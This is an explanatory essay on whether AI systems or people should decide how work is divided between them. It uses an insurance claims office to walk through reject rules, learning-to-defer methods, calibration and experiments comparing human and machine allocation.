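# Should AI systems or humans decide who does which work?

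## What it means for an AI to decide who does what

When people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems share work, someone or something has to divide it between them. Engineers have studied this problem, called function allocation, since the mid-twentieth century, and for much of that time they assumed that a human designer would divide the work. Software now does part of this. In ride-hailing and logistics, "algorithmic management" systems assign tasks to workers, put those tasks in order and set performance measures (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, *Intelligent AI Delegation*, 2026).

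Suppose an insurance office has 1,000 claims to settle, and both its AI system and its human assessors can read a claim and approve or refuse it. Each claim is a case, meaning one unit of work that a person or the AI can handle. The decision about who handles a case is its allocation. The assessors could pick claims from the pile themselves, or the head of claims could hand them out. Under machine allocation, the AI could read every claim first, settle the ones it rates as safe and pass the rest to the assessors. If it settles 700 claims and passes on 300, it has made 1,000 allocation decisions, and a person might never look at the 700 it settled.

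### Four questions that are easy to run together

- Who handles the claim?
- Who decides who handles it?
- Who sets the rule for that decision?
- Who answers for the result?

Suppose an insurer's AI assigns a storm damage claim to a human assessor because its confidence in its own answer is below 90 per cent, and she wrongly refuses the claim. The head of claims had chosen that threshold some months earlier, on the software vendor's advice. That choice set an allocation policy, a general rule fixed in advance about which cases go to whom. These facts do not yet establish who owes the customer an explanation.

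Who does the work and who decides how it is divided can vary independently. An AI might settle 900 of the 1,000 claims under a policy that the head of claims wrote and can withdraw tomorrow. People then do little of the work but still control how it is divided. In another office, people might settle all 1,000 claims while software assigns each one to a named assessor, so they do all of the work but have no say in who does what. Ride-hailing drivers are in roughly that position. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) also finds, in older research on how people work with machines, that the division of work, the degree of automation and the amount of human control are different things, and that a lot of automation can go together with a lot of human control.

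Tomašev and his co-authors define delegation to include both allocating work and transferring authority, responsibility and accountability. By that definition, an office that routes a claim to an assessor has only started to delegate it. The office still has to decide what she may do with the claim and what she will answer for. People outside the research field seem to make similar distinctions. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) examines what people want from AI agents at work and in daily life. Its participants judged separately how much an AI should carry out, how closely humans should stay involved, how far the AI should lead and who should have authority over consequential decisions.

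System designers sometimes distinguish between who would do a task better and who has the authority to decide. *Human Tool* (2026) describes a framework for AI agents that call on people for parts of a job. The system splits the job into pieces and decides whether the AI or a person should do each one. It calls on a person when the person is more capable, when the person has information the AI lacks, or when the decision needs explicit human responsibility or authorisation. This last ground applies regardless of who would do the piece better. But the system also determines when a decision needs human authority, so a person's right to decide depends on the system detecting that the right applies.

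### The worker and the manager

"Let a human choose" is ambiguous because the human could be the worker or the manager. A worker chooses which cases to keep and which to hand over. For example, an insurance assessor might keep a claim about a burst pipe and give the AI one about a cracked windscreen. A manager, or the institution behind the manager, assigns cases to other people. The assessor knows how tired she is and which claims confuse her. The head of claims sees error rates for the whole team and does not have to do the work he assigns.

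The survey in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) happens to match the two roles. It collected about 1,000 responses on how much AI involvement people wanted in 100 tasks, from medical diagnosis to cleaning the house. Half of the participants imagined doing the task themselves, and the other half imagined asking someone else to do it. Only the first group answered questions about motivation, because people who hand a task to someone else don't experience doing it. Both groups most often preferred that a human lead and an AI assist, and on average participants did not prefer full automation for any of the tasks. On a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was only 0.063 among people imagining their own work and 0.174 among those imagining handing it to someone else. The averages are weak evidence about any particular task today, because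 each group gave only about five answers per task and participants had the AI of 2019 in mind. The low agreement is more interesting because it suggests that if an office let its assessors choose, each would allocate the work differently.

In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to act as managers. Each participant assigned each project in a series to either an AI or a human worker, knowing how accurate both would probably be and how much the worker would enjoy the project compared with the alternative. Participants weighed enjoyment as well as accuracy. In the first experiment, which didn't specify how important the projects were, about 3.5 points of enjoyment offset one point of accuracy, so a worker who was 10 points less accurate than the AI tended to get the project once the enjoyment score reached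 about 35. In the second, offsetting one point of accuracy took about 3 points of enjoyment for low-stakes projects and about 6 for high-stakes ones.

The same experiments gave the manager's role to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Most of the 21 models also gave weight to the worker's enjoyment, but they differed widely in how much, and 13 differed significantly from people when the stakes were unspecified. When the stakes were high, five models never let enjoyment override accuracy. An office that lets an AI assign work therefore gets that model's trade-off between accuracy and enjoyment, which won't necessarily maximise accuracy. The participants were playing a role, with accuracy figures that real managers seldom have, and nobody's actual job depended on their choices. Collins and colleagues make no recommendation about how managers should choose.

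### What a good split requires

Dividing the claims can raise the number of correct decisions only if the AI and the assessors make mistakes on different claims, a condition researchers call complementarity. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 claims are routine and 200 are unusual, and the AI and the assessors perform as follows.

| Who handles the claims | Right on 800 routine claims | Right on 200 unusual claims | Total right |
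|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 760 | 120 | 880 |
| Assessors alone | 720 | 170 | 890 |
| AI takes routine, assessors take unusual | 760 | 170 | 930 |

The split produces more correct decisions than either the AI or the assessors would alone, although neither has improved at anything. The whole gain comes from sorting the claims correctly. If the office sent 800 claims to the AI and 200 to the assessors at random, it could expect about 882 correct decisions, which is worse than leaving everything to the assessors. And if the AI were better at unusual claims too, the office would have no reason, on accuracy alone, to send the assessors any claims.

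Complementarity also varies by type of work. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an AI broke questions into subtasks and passed the ones it was unsure about to people. It gave people 48.6 per cent of the subtasks for factual questions that needed several look-ups, but 0.5 per cent for questions about long texts. The combination outperformed both the AI alone and unassisted people on one set of questions, but only tied with the AI on another. The comparison covered 122 questions across all the sets, so the results for each set are rough.

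Whoever decides who does what needs metaknowledge, the ability to tell which cases they will get right. An assessor can be excellent at settling claims but poor at this, so she may hand over claims she would have settled correctly and keep ones she will get wrong. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes choosing what to delegate as a separate demand that requires people to monitor themselves and match their confidence to their accuracy.

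Machines need metaknowledge too, and being good at a task does not guarantee it. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) tested whether language models could judge when to answer a question and when to pass it to a teammate. One model kept a question on the ground that its teammate had been right less than half the time. That is a bad reason unless the model itself had done better, since a teammate who is right 38 per cent of the time is still worth asking if the model is right only 22 per cent of the time. Several research groups have run experiments comparing how well people and machines assign work.

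### From "who does what" to "who decides the switch"

Research on function allocation began with a 1951 report on air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, in which Fitts and nine fellow psychologists compared the abilities of people and machines. They thought humans were better at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding fast and with smooth force, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once. Engineers came to call this the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Read literally, the list gives a simple method, which is to assign each function to whichever is better at it.

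The report was more careful than the method that grew out of it. It compared people only with "present-day machines" and conceded that some of its claims were little better than informed opinion. It also warned that a controller could not take over in an emergency without an adequate understanding of the traffic at that moment and shortly before. We can call this kind of knowledge "overview", meaning a person's grasp of the whole stream of work, including the cases he or she does not handle. An assessor who sees only the 200 unusual claims may know those well but not know what the AI is doing with the other 800.

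For decisions that either a pilot or a ground controller could make, the report proposed that the better-informed person should decide, other things being equal. Pilots know about ice and fuel, while controllers know about traffic over a wide area. Fitts applied this principle only to people, but anyone who thinks an AI should allocate claims because it is the better judge of who will get them right is extending it to a machine.

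The list drew criticism for decades, including from Fitts himself, who wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by making a list and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". Jordan objected in 1963 that a machine can replace a person to the extent that the person becomes comparable to it, and that what matters is how the two complement each other. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, rejected the idea of swapping one for the other, because automation changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. If the AI in the claims office takes the 800 routine claims, for example, the assessors have a new job that consists entirely of unusual ones.

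De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the Fitts list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They argue that the list captures the main regularity of automation, which is that functions go to machines once machines do them better, and that rival theories are either too narrow or too vague to test. But they present it as an explanation of past allocations, and expressly not as a guide for engineers. Even if they are right, a theory of what tends to get automated does not settle what should be automated or who should choose.

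The present question arose from another weakness of the list, which is that it treats allocation as fixed. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, observes that traditionally, once a designer gave a function to a person or a machine, it stayed there. But an operator who is better than the machine in the morning may be worse after ten hours or under time pressure. Pilots were already changing the allocation during a flight. They usually controlled both course and altitude themselves at take-off, often gave altitude to the automation in the climb, handed over both in cruise and took one back for the descent. No fixed assignment of the two functions would have been practical. Inagaki concludes that designers must ask "who does what and when", and dynamic allocation, which can change during the work, answers that question. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation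 in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes the same move away from fixed roles in robotics.

Under static allocation, the designer divides the work before it begins. If the division can change during the work, somebody has to decide when it changes, and designers can write rules for this that a computer applies on its own. Automation researchers now speak of adaptive automation when the machine starts the change and adaptable automation when the human does. Inagaki weighs letting the computer decide against the principle that a human must keep final authority over automation, and finds no clear-cut answer. He also quotes the engineer William Rouse's objection to leaving the decision with the human, which is that a person with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without one.

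The head of claims could write a static policy in an afternoon, such as one that sends motor claims to the AI and liability claims to the assessors. To allocate all 1,000 claims individually on their merits, he would have to read them, and reading a claim is a large part of settling it. The AI can read them all cheaply, which makes machine allocation attractive even before anyone has shown that the AI allocates them well.

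### The argument for machine allocation

The case for letting the AI allocate the claims comes down to three premises:

1. Machine allocation gives better results than allocation by people.
2. Better results settle who should allocate, unless the change costs something of greater weight.
3. The change costs nothing of greater weight.

If all three hold, the office should let the AI decide who does what. Each of them is in dispute.

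## How a machine decides which cases to keep and which to pass on

The first premise, that machine allocation gives better results, depends partly on how the AI allocates work. In per-case routing, the AI scores each case, and a rule based on that score determines who handles it. Researchers call it deferral when the AI passes a case to a human instead of deciding it.

Suppose the insurance office's AI reads all 1,000 claims and gives a confidence level for each answer, and that the claims fall into three groups. Suppose also, for now, that the assessors are right on 85 per cent of claims of every kind.

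| AI's confidence | Claims | AI's accuracy | AI gets right | Assessors get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 98% | 588 | 510 |
| Medium | 250 | 80% | 200 | 212.5 |
| Low | 150 | 50% | 75 | 127.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 86.3% | 863 | 850 |

The figures include half claims because they are averages. If the AI keeps the high-confidence group and passes on the other 400 claims, the office can expect 588 + 340 = 928 correct decisions, 65 more than if the AI decided every claim.

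### Keeping a case when confidence is high enough

The oldest rule of this kind is the reject rule, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957. "Reject" here means that the AI declines to answer, not that it refuses the claim. For a case $x$, the AI estimates the probability of each possible answer $k$ and takes the largest:

$$p(x) = \max_k P(k \mid x)$$

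It keeps the case if $p(x)$ is at least some threshold $T$, and otherwise passes it on.

The threshold for keeping a case depends on the losses from errors and deferrals. Let a wrong decision have a loss of 1 and a deferral a loss of $c$. If the AI is right with probability $p(x)$, keeping the case has an expected loss of $1 - p(x)$, so the AI should keep it when $1 - p(x) < c$, or equivalently when $p(x) > 1 - c$. If $c$ is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it then makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because the AI keeps the case either way. The probability estimates therefore only have to fall on the correct side of the threshold.

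In the claims office, the assessor has a 15 per cent chance of getting a deferred claim wrong, so $c$ is at least 0.15. At that value the threshold is 0.85, which produces the split with 928 correct decisions. But assessors' time also costs money, so setting the threshold involves deciding how much that time is worth. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) allows for this by adding a fixed penalty for consulting the expert to the penalty for the expert's errors. If the office values the time spent on one claim at 0.06 of a wrong decision, $c$ rises to 0.21, the threshold drops to 0.79 and the AI keeps the medium group.

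The assessors might instead have time to read only 150 claims. The AI should then pass on the 150 it is least confident about, and the expected total is 588 + 200 + 127.5 = 915.5. This keeps most of the gain, because assessors add the most on low-confidence claims.

Chow proved that his rule gives the best possible trade-off between errors and deferrals if the probabilities are exactly right. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto note in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) that real systems never meet this condition. The rule also gives every deferral the same penalty, as if the person receiving the cases were equally good at all of them.

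### Comparing the AI with the person

Suppose the assessors are right on only 45 per cent of the 150 hardest claims and 85 per cent of the rest. A rule that uses only the AI's confidence gives the assessors both groups on which the AI is weaker, and gets 588 + 212.5 + 67.5 = 868 claims right. A rule that also uses the assessors' accuracy leaves the hardest group with the AI, which is right on half of those claims, and gets 875.5 right.

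That difference is small, but it grows when the assessors have less time. If they can review only 150 claims, the confidence rule gives them the group they are worst at, and the total falls to 855.5, below the AI's 863 on its own. The other rule sends them 150 of the medium claims, and the total is 870.5.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, put this comparison into a "triage score":

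$$\tau(x) = f(x) - g(x)$$

Each case's score is $f(x) - g(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the human's expected error on the case and $g(x)$ is the AI's. The AI takes the cases with the highest scores. In the example, the high-confidence claims score 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.13, the hardest claims score 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05, and the medium claims score 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05, so the medium claims should go to a person first.

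In the full version, human error also depends on effort $k$, which could be minutes spent or the number of people who look at a case. The office then chooses a set $S$ of cases for the AI, and an effort $k_x$ for each case in the remaining set $T$, so as to minimise

$$\sum_{x \in S} g(x) + \sum_{x \in T} f(x, k_x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x \in T} k_x \le B$$

where $B$ is the total human effort available. Every claim the AI settles frees some effort for the claims that remain.

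Raghu and colleagues tried this on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to detect diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. They trained one neural network to make the diagnosis, a second to predict when the first would be wrong and a third to predict when doctors would disagree. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5 per cent and the AI alone about 4 per cent. Splitting the images between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5 per cent. Doctors were more reliable than the AI on only about 5 per cent of the images, so part of the gain came from having several doctors look at each image the AI passed on. The diagnostic network's own uncertainty also worked as a score for choosing which images to pass on, though less well than the other two networks' predictions.

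Raghu and colleagues simulated this arrangement by drawing from grades that doctors had already given, so the result depends on doctors performing the same when they see only the images that were difficult for the AI. They also compared many ways of dividing the images, so the best one may look a little better than it would on new patients. However, sorting the images by true error rates worked much better than sorting them by predicted ones, so better predictions could bring larger gains.

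### Training the AI and the router together

Both of these rules can work with an already trained AI. "Learning to defer" instead trains the classifier, which answers, and the router, which decides who answers, as one system. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the idea and showed that the reject rule is the special case of learning to defer in which the human's expected error is the same on every case.

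The training aims to minimise the errors of the whole team. Let $h(x)$ be the AI's answer, $m$ the human's answer and $y$ the correct one, and let $r(x)$ be 1 when the router passes the case on and 0 when it does not. The team's error rate is

$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[h(x) \ne y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=0] + \mathbf{1}[m \ne y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=1]\big]$$

Each bold 1 equals 1 if the statement in its brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formula counts the AI's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the human's mistakes on the cases the AI passes on.

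Computers cannot easily minimise this quantity directly. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a substitute that they can. For the claims office it would work like this:

1. Collect past claims, each with the correct decision and an assessor's own decision.
2. Give the AI a third option, "pass on", next to "approve" and "refuse".
3. In training, always reward the AI for the correct decision, and also reward "pass on" whenever the assessor was right.
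4. On a new claim, take whichever option scores highest.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that the ideal solution to this training problem passes a case on exactly when the human is at least as likely to be right as the AI's best answer. This is the same comparison as before, so training the parts together helps only because real models have limited data and capacity. If the assessors handle liability claims very well, an AI that can't learn everything should concentrate on other claims, but training it without reference to the assessors does not steer it toward them.

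Joint training helped most when data was scarce. In a test on small photographs, with a simulated expert who knew half of the ten categories perfectly and guessed on the rest, joint training on 2,000 images got 70.1 per cent right, compared with 62.3 per cent when the parts were trained separately. In a more realistic test, where the simulated person gave answers in the same proportions as real crowdworkers, joint training got 96.3 per cent right and separate training 95.1 per cent. But the jointly trained system kept only 52 per cent of the images, while the separately trained one kept 79 per cent, so joint training used more than twice as much human work.

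Madras and colleagues also simulated their decision-makers. In one experiment, the simulated human and the AI predicted which criminal defendants would reoffend. The human was less accurate overall and unreliable about younger defendants. The best combinations of the two still beat either alone, because the system learned to defer to the human more often on older defendants. However, the simulated human was also told whether each defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, which revealed the answer for those who had. The AI lacked this information. The experiment shows that the method can find a person's strengths when they exist, but it provides little evidence of how much a real judge would add.

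Dividing cases in a way that scores well on accuracy can still be unfair. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English as offensive than it did other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the AI alone and 0.03 for a simulated moderator, but it rose to 0.449 when a confidence comparison divided the tweets between them. Joint training did not produce a significantly smaller gap.

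Specialisation also has a drawback. Leitão (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, objects that an AI trained to ignore the cases it passes on will be bad at them. It can't advise the assessor who receives the claim or cover for her when she is ill. An office that expects its AI to do either would do better to train the classifier on all the claims and add the router afterwards, even if that reduces accuracy somewhat.

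### What makes the rules fail

All three methods need an estimate of how likely the AI is to be right. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so a well-calibrated AI is right on 80 per cent of the answers it gives at 80 per cent confidence. Suppose the office's AI reports 90 per cent confidence on the medium group but is right on only 80 per cent of those claims. With a threshold of 0.85, it keeps them, and the total falls from 928 to 915.5. If it reports 90 per cent on the hardest group too, it keeps every claim and the total falls back to 863.

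Poor calibration does less harm when the office fixes the number of deferrals instead of the threshold. An AI that adds ten points to every confidence still ranks the claims in the same order, so the 150 claims it is least confident about don't change. When the errors in confidence differ by type of answer, Fumera and colleagues recommend a separate threshold for each type. An AI that is overconfident when it approves claims and underconfident when it refuses them would need a higher threshold for approvals than for refusals. They reported better accuracy when they classified crops from remote-sensing images this way, but they chose the thresholds on the test data, which favours a method with more thresholds to adjust.

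Changed data is harder to deal with. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. A claim is ambiguous if similar claims had different outcomes, and the reject rule is designed for such claims. A claim is novel if the AI saw little or nothing like it in training, as with the first claims for fires caused by electric scooter batteries. The AI may be very confident about a novel claim without good reason, so the office needs to check separately how unusual each claim is.

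Leitão describes another difficulty with learning to defer. The method needs human decisions on all the training cases, but in everyday work one person decides each case the AI passes on, and no human decides the rest. The office therefore can't simply retrain the system on its recent claims when conditions change.

A rule can also rest on a wrong estimate of how accurate a person is. Leitão notes that learning to defer strictly requires a prediction from every member of staff on every training case, which few offices could collect. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. Pooling estimates the accuracy of the average assessor, but each claim goes to a particular assessor. Suppose two assessors get 75 of the hardest claims each, and one is right on 90 per cent of them and the other on 30 per cent. Their average of 60 per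 cent is higher than the AI's 50 per cent, so a rule based on the average passes on all 150 claims, and the assessors get 90 right. A rule with a separate estimate for each assessor leaves the second assessor's share with the AI, which raises the total to 105.

Limited time makes it harder still, because the best person for one claim may be more useful on another. Suppose a senior assessor is right on 95 per cent of easy claims and 90 per cent of hard ones, a junior is right on 90 and 50 per cent respectively, and each has time for one claim. If an easy claim arrives first and goes to the senior, the junior gets the hard one that follows, and the pair can expect 1.45 correct decisions. Saving the senior for the hard claim raises that to 1.8. Leitão objects that learning to defer looks for the best person for each case without considering how many cases that person can handle. Researchers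 are still working on these problems. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites recent methods for missing human decisions, workload and data that changes over time, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses settings where the available experts vary.

No router can correct errors that the AI and the humans share. Madras and colleagues give the example of a rare form of melanoma that lacks the usual pigment. The AI is bad at detecting it, but the doctor is worse, so the AI should keep the case despite its uncertainty. The patient still gets a poor diagnosis, and only a better test or a better doctor would fix that.

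The system can also miss errors that people share. Raghu and colleagues trained their diagnostic network on doctors' grades and predicted human error from disagreement between doctors. If all the doctors misread a certain kind of image in the same way, the network would learn the mistake and the error predictor would rate the doctors as reliable on those images. Raghu and colleagues did check the final results against diagnoses that several doctors had agreed on after discussion, which would catch some of these mistakes. An office that judges its AI against its assessors' past decisions has no such check. Even when everything works, the AI gets 12 of the 600 high-confidence claims wrong, and all of these rules leave those 12 with the AI.

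### Whether language models can predict their own success

The rules so far are designed for an AI built to sort cases into a few categories. An office that uses a large language model could instead ask it how likely it is to succeed. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, found that sufficiently large models could estimate, to some extent, how much information they held on a topic. But that is a different ability from predicting whether they will complete a task.

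Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested the second ability in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* In their first experiment, they asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks before any attempt, and separately had the models do the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still tended to give higher probabilities to the tasks they would solve than to the ones they would fail, so they could tell the two apart better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models did show improvement.

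In the second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row and could accept or decline each one. It earned a dollar for a correct solution and lost a dollar for a wrong one. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. They ran 512 sequences, and the models could see how their earlier attempts had turned out. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth offer and made more money. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. All the models continued to predict success more than half the time, even after failing repeatedly.

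The models' choices were close to rational given the probabilities they estimated, so their bad decisions came from bad estimates. The models that earned more did so mainly by accepting fewer jobs, with little improvement in telling good jobs from bad ones. The claims office can fix overconfidence fairly easily. If a model gives 95 per cent confidence but is right 80 per cent of the time, the office can compare its past confidence with its results and raise the threshold. But if the model gives much the same confidence to claims it gets right and claims it gets wrong, no threshold will separate them.

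In the third experiment, ten models worked on up to 500 longer software repairs, each taking as many as 70 steps, and estimated their chances of success after every step. The final estimate was significantly better than the first at separating successes from failures for only four of the ten, and all the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Models trained to reason at length before answering did no better than the others. An agent whose confidence rises while it is failing will hand the job over late or not at all.

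The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and developers have released stronger ones since. The models also ran without hidden reasoning in the first two experiments, because they could otherwise have solved the task before giving their estimates. The results are good evidence that self-prediction did not automatically improve with ability across these models, but they don't show how overconfident the latest ones are.

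One possible remedy is to rely less on the model's stated confidence. Wang and Shu's *MetaCogAgent* (2026) bases 60 per cent of each agent's score on its stated confidence and 40 per cent on its past success with that type of task. If the score is too low, the task goes to another agent. The system got 82.4 per cent of 700 tasks right, against 65.3 per cent for a single agent. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 5.1 points on easy tasks and 13.2 on hard ones, so confidence was least reliable where deferral matters most. This is weak evidence for the claims office, because the agents were all copies of GPT-4 with different instructions, GPT-4 also wrote the tasks, and no agent ever passed a task to a person.

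Barkan and colleagues had no human baseline either, because paying people to attempt the long programming tasks would have cost too much. They cite a study by Cash and colleagues on trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures, in which language models predicted which answers they would get right about as well as people did, or better.

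## Whether machines divide work better than people do

If language models predict their own successes about as well as people do, that ability alone is no reason to prefer either for assigning work. The best-known direct comparison used an older kind of AI, an image classifier, which divided the work much better than people did. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) had people and the classifier label the same photographs. Together they outperformed the classifier alone when the classifier passed photographs to people, but not when people passed photographs to the classifier.

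### The photograph experiment

The test consisted of 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Each photograph came with ten possible labels, one of them correct, and 13 example pictures for each label. The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, a neural network that gives every label a score, which can be used to estimate how likely the label is to be right.

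In August 2018, Fügener and colleagues recruited 449 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and split them at random into three groups:

- 149 people labelled all 100 photographs themselves.
- 154 people had an extra button that handed the photograph to the AI. They knew how accurate the AI was overall but did not see its answer. They earned 5 cents for every correct label, whether it was theirs or the AI's.
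- 146 people also labelled everything, and the researchers used their answers afterwards to work out how an AI that passed photographs to them would have done. The AI kept a photograph if its highest score was at least 0.717, which was the average accuracy of people working alone. Otherwise the person's answer counted.

| Arrangement | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People can pass photographs to the AI | 74.0% |
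| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI can pass photographs to people | 87.0% |
| Best possible split | 89.9% |

The button raised people's accuracy by about 2.4 points, which could be due to chance, and they were still less accurate than the AI alone. They would have earned more by pressing it every time.

Under the best possible split, a photograph counts as correct if either the person or the AI got it right. People alone were about 18 points short of that, and the button recovered only about 2 of those. The AI alone was about 13 points short, and passing photographs to people recovered 10. The gain hardly depended on who the people were, since only 3 of the 146 person-AI pairs did worse than the AI alone.

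### Why people passed on the wrong photographs

The best possible split did better than the AI alone, which shows that people and the AI were good at different photographs. People must therefore have either failed to recognise which ones to hand over or recognised them and kept them anyway. Fügener and colleagues ran another experiment, with 453 new participants, to find out which.

Participants could all use the AI, and they rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group chose freely which photographs to hand over to the AI. Another was advised to hand over any they rated below 4. For the third group, software handed those photographs over automatically.

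| Group | Photographs handed over | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Advice | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Automatic handover | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Only the difference between automatic handover and free choice was statistically significant, and only barely. Handing over more than twice as many photographs brought people's accuracy roughly level with that of the AI working alone, so an employer who cared only about accuracy could have used the AI without them.

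People who received the advice mostly followed it, which suggests they were willing to use the AI. People in every group were more likely to hand over photographs they felt unsure about. But their certainty was a poor guide to difficulty among the 41 hardest photographs, which fewer than 70 per cent of people had labelled correctly when working alone. In the free-choice group, average certainty was about 2.8 for a photograph that 20 per cent of people got right and 2.9 for one that 60 per cent got right. On the easier photographs, it rose from about 3.0 where 75 per cent were right to 3.7 where 95 per cent were.

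People's certainty was informative across the whole set of photographs, even though it failed on the hard ones, so Fügener and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that people lacked metaknowledge. When people in the free-choice group kept a photograph, they were right 43 per cent of the time at certainty 1, 52 per cent at 2, 68 per cent at 3 and 87 per cent at 4. Going by how people did alone in the earlier experiment, a group that handed over a random third of the photographs could have expected to get about 73.5 per cent right. Automatic handover reached 77.5 per cent, so sorting by certainty added roughly 4 points.

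Two other things probably held people back. One is that they knew only the AI's overall accuracy. If people with automatic handover were right on 87 per cent of the photographs they kept, the AI can have been right on only about 60 per cent of those it received, compared with 77 per cent overall. Many photographs that were hard for people were also hard for the AI, so handing those over gained little. The other is reluctance to hand photographs over, which the experiment doesn't quite rule out. People with automatic handover reported higher certainty than the other groups, and Fügener and colleagues suggest that some may have overstated it to keep their photographs.

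### What the design leaves open

Participants in the 87 per cent condition labelled all 100 photographs, and the researchers discarded the answers the AI would not have asked for, so nobody actually worked under machine allocation. As in Raghu and colleagues' simulation with doctors, the result therefore depends on people doing equally well when they see only the difficult cases. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, offers some reassurance. It reports that Hemmer and colleagues found better task performance when an AI delegated to people, whether or not the people knew about it.

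The researchers wrote the AI's rule and took its threshold from the measured accuracy of 149 people doing the same task. A claims office would seldom have such a good figure for its assessors, but it might not need one, because every threshold between 0.65 and 0.81 gave more than 84 per cent correct. The experiment is evidence for letting a machine apply a rule that people have set and tested, but it did not test letting a machine decide how work should be divided.

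The AI also had the advantage of familiar material. Its developers had trained it on ImageNet, and its scores were very well calibrated on average, since they implied 76.9 correct labels and it got 77. Fügener and colleagues tested this advantage in 2021 by reducing the photographs' resolution. The AI's accuracy fell to 54 per cent, and people working alone got 48.1 per cent. People who could delegate got 51.2 per cent and handed over only 7.6 per cent of the photographs. When the researchers again simulated an AI that passed photographs to people, the combination reached about 63 per cent with the best threshold and beat both the AI alone and people alone at every threshold below 0.95. This is fairly strong evidence that the result does not depend on perfect calibration, although blurred photographs of familiar objects are less novel than a type of claim that the AI has never seen.

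Finally, the experiment counted correct labels but did not account for the human time spent. This matters most when comparing machine allocation with full automation, which uses no human time, and less when comparing machine with human allocation, because people who could delegate still labelled most of the photographs themselves.

### When the AI is a language model

Inception v3, a model from the 2010s, was only about five points better than the people it worked with. A language model can be much further ahead, which leaves an allocator less to gain. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 68.9 per cent of 952 test questions right, while the majority answer of three to five members of the public was right on 49.9 per cent. The researchers then tested several rules for choosing whose answer to take, based on the model's confidence and, in some versions,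 the people's as well. The best rule got 69.3 per cent right, 0.4 points more than the model alone.

The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9 per cent of the questions, so a perfect allocator could have added about nine percentage points to the model's accuracy. The model's confidence was not a reliable way to identify those questions, because it was about as high for many wrong answers as for right ones. When its confidence was low, the questions were often hard for people too. On the 122 test questions chosen for low confidence, the model got 37.7 per cent right and unassisted people got 28.4 per cent, so passing all of them to people would have lowered accuracy.

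The failure was clearest on questions about detecting deception, where the model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. Yet on these questions, people and the model had the kind of complementarity an allocator needs. People tended to notice social manipulation, while the model tended to detect technical threats. People also slightly outperformed the model on one set of these questions, by 83.3 to 81.7 per cent, the only set where they did.

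The study was too small to distinguish a gain of 0.4 points from zero, and experts would probably have helped more than members of the public on advanced science questions. It also did not have people choose which questions to hand over, so it does not show that people would have allocated them better. But it does show that machine allocation does not always produce gains as large as the one in the photograph experiment. Confidence-based routing recovered about three quarters of the possible gain in that experiment and about a twentieth in this study.

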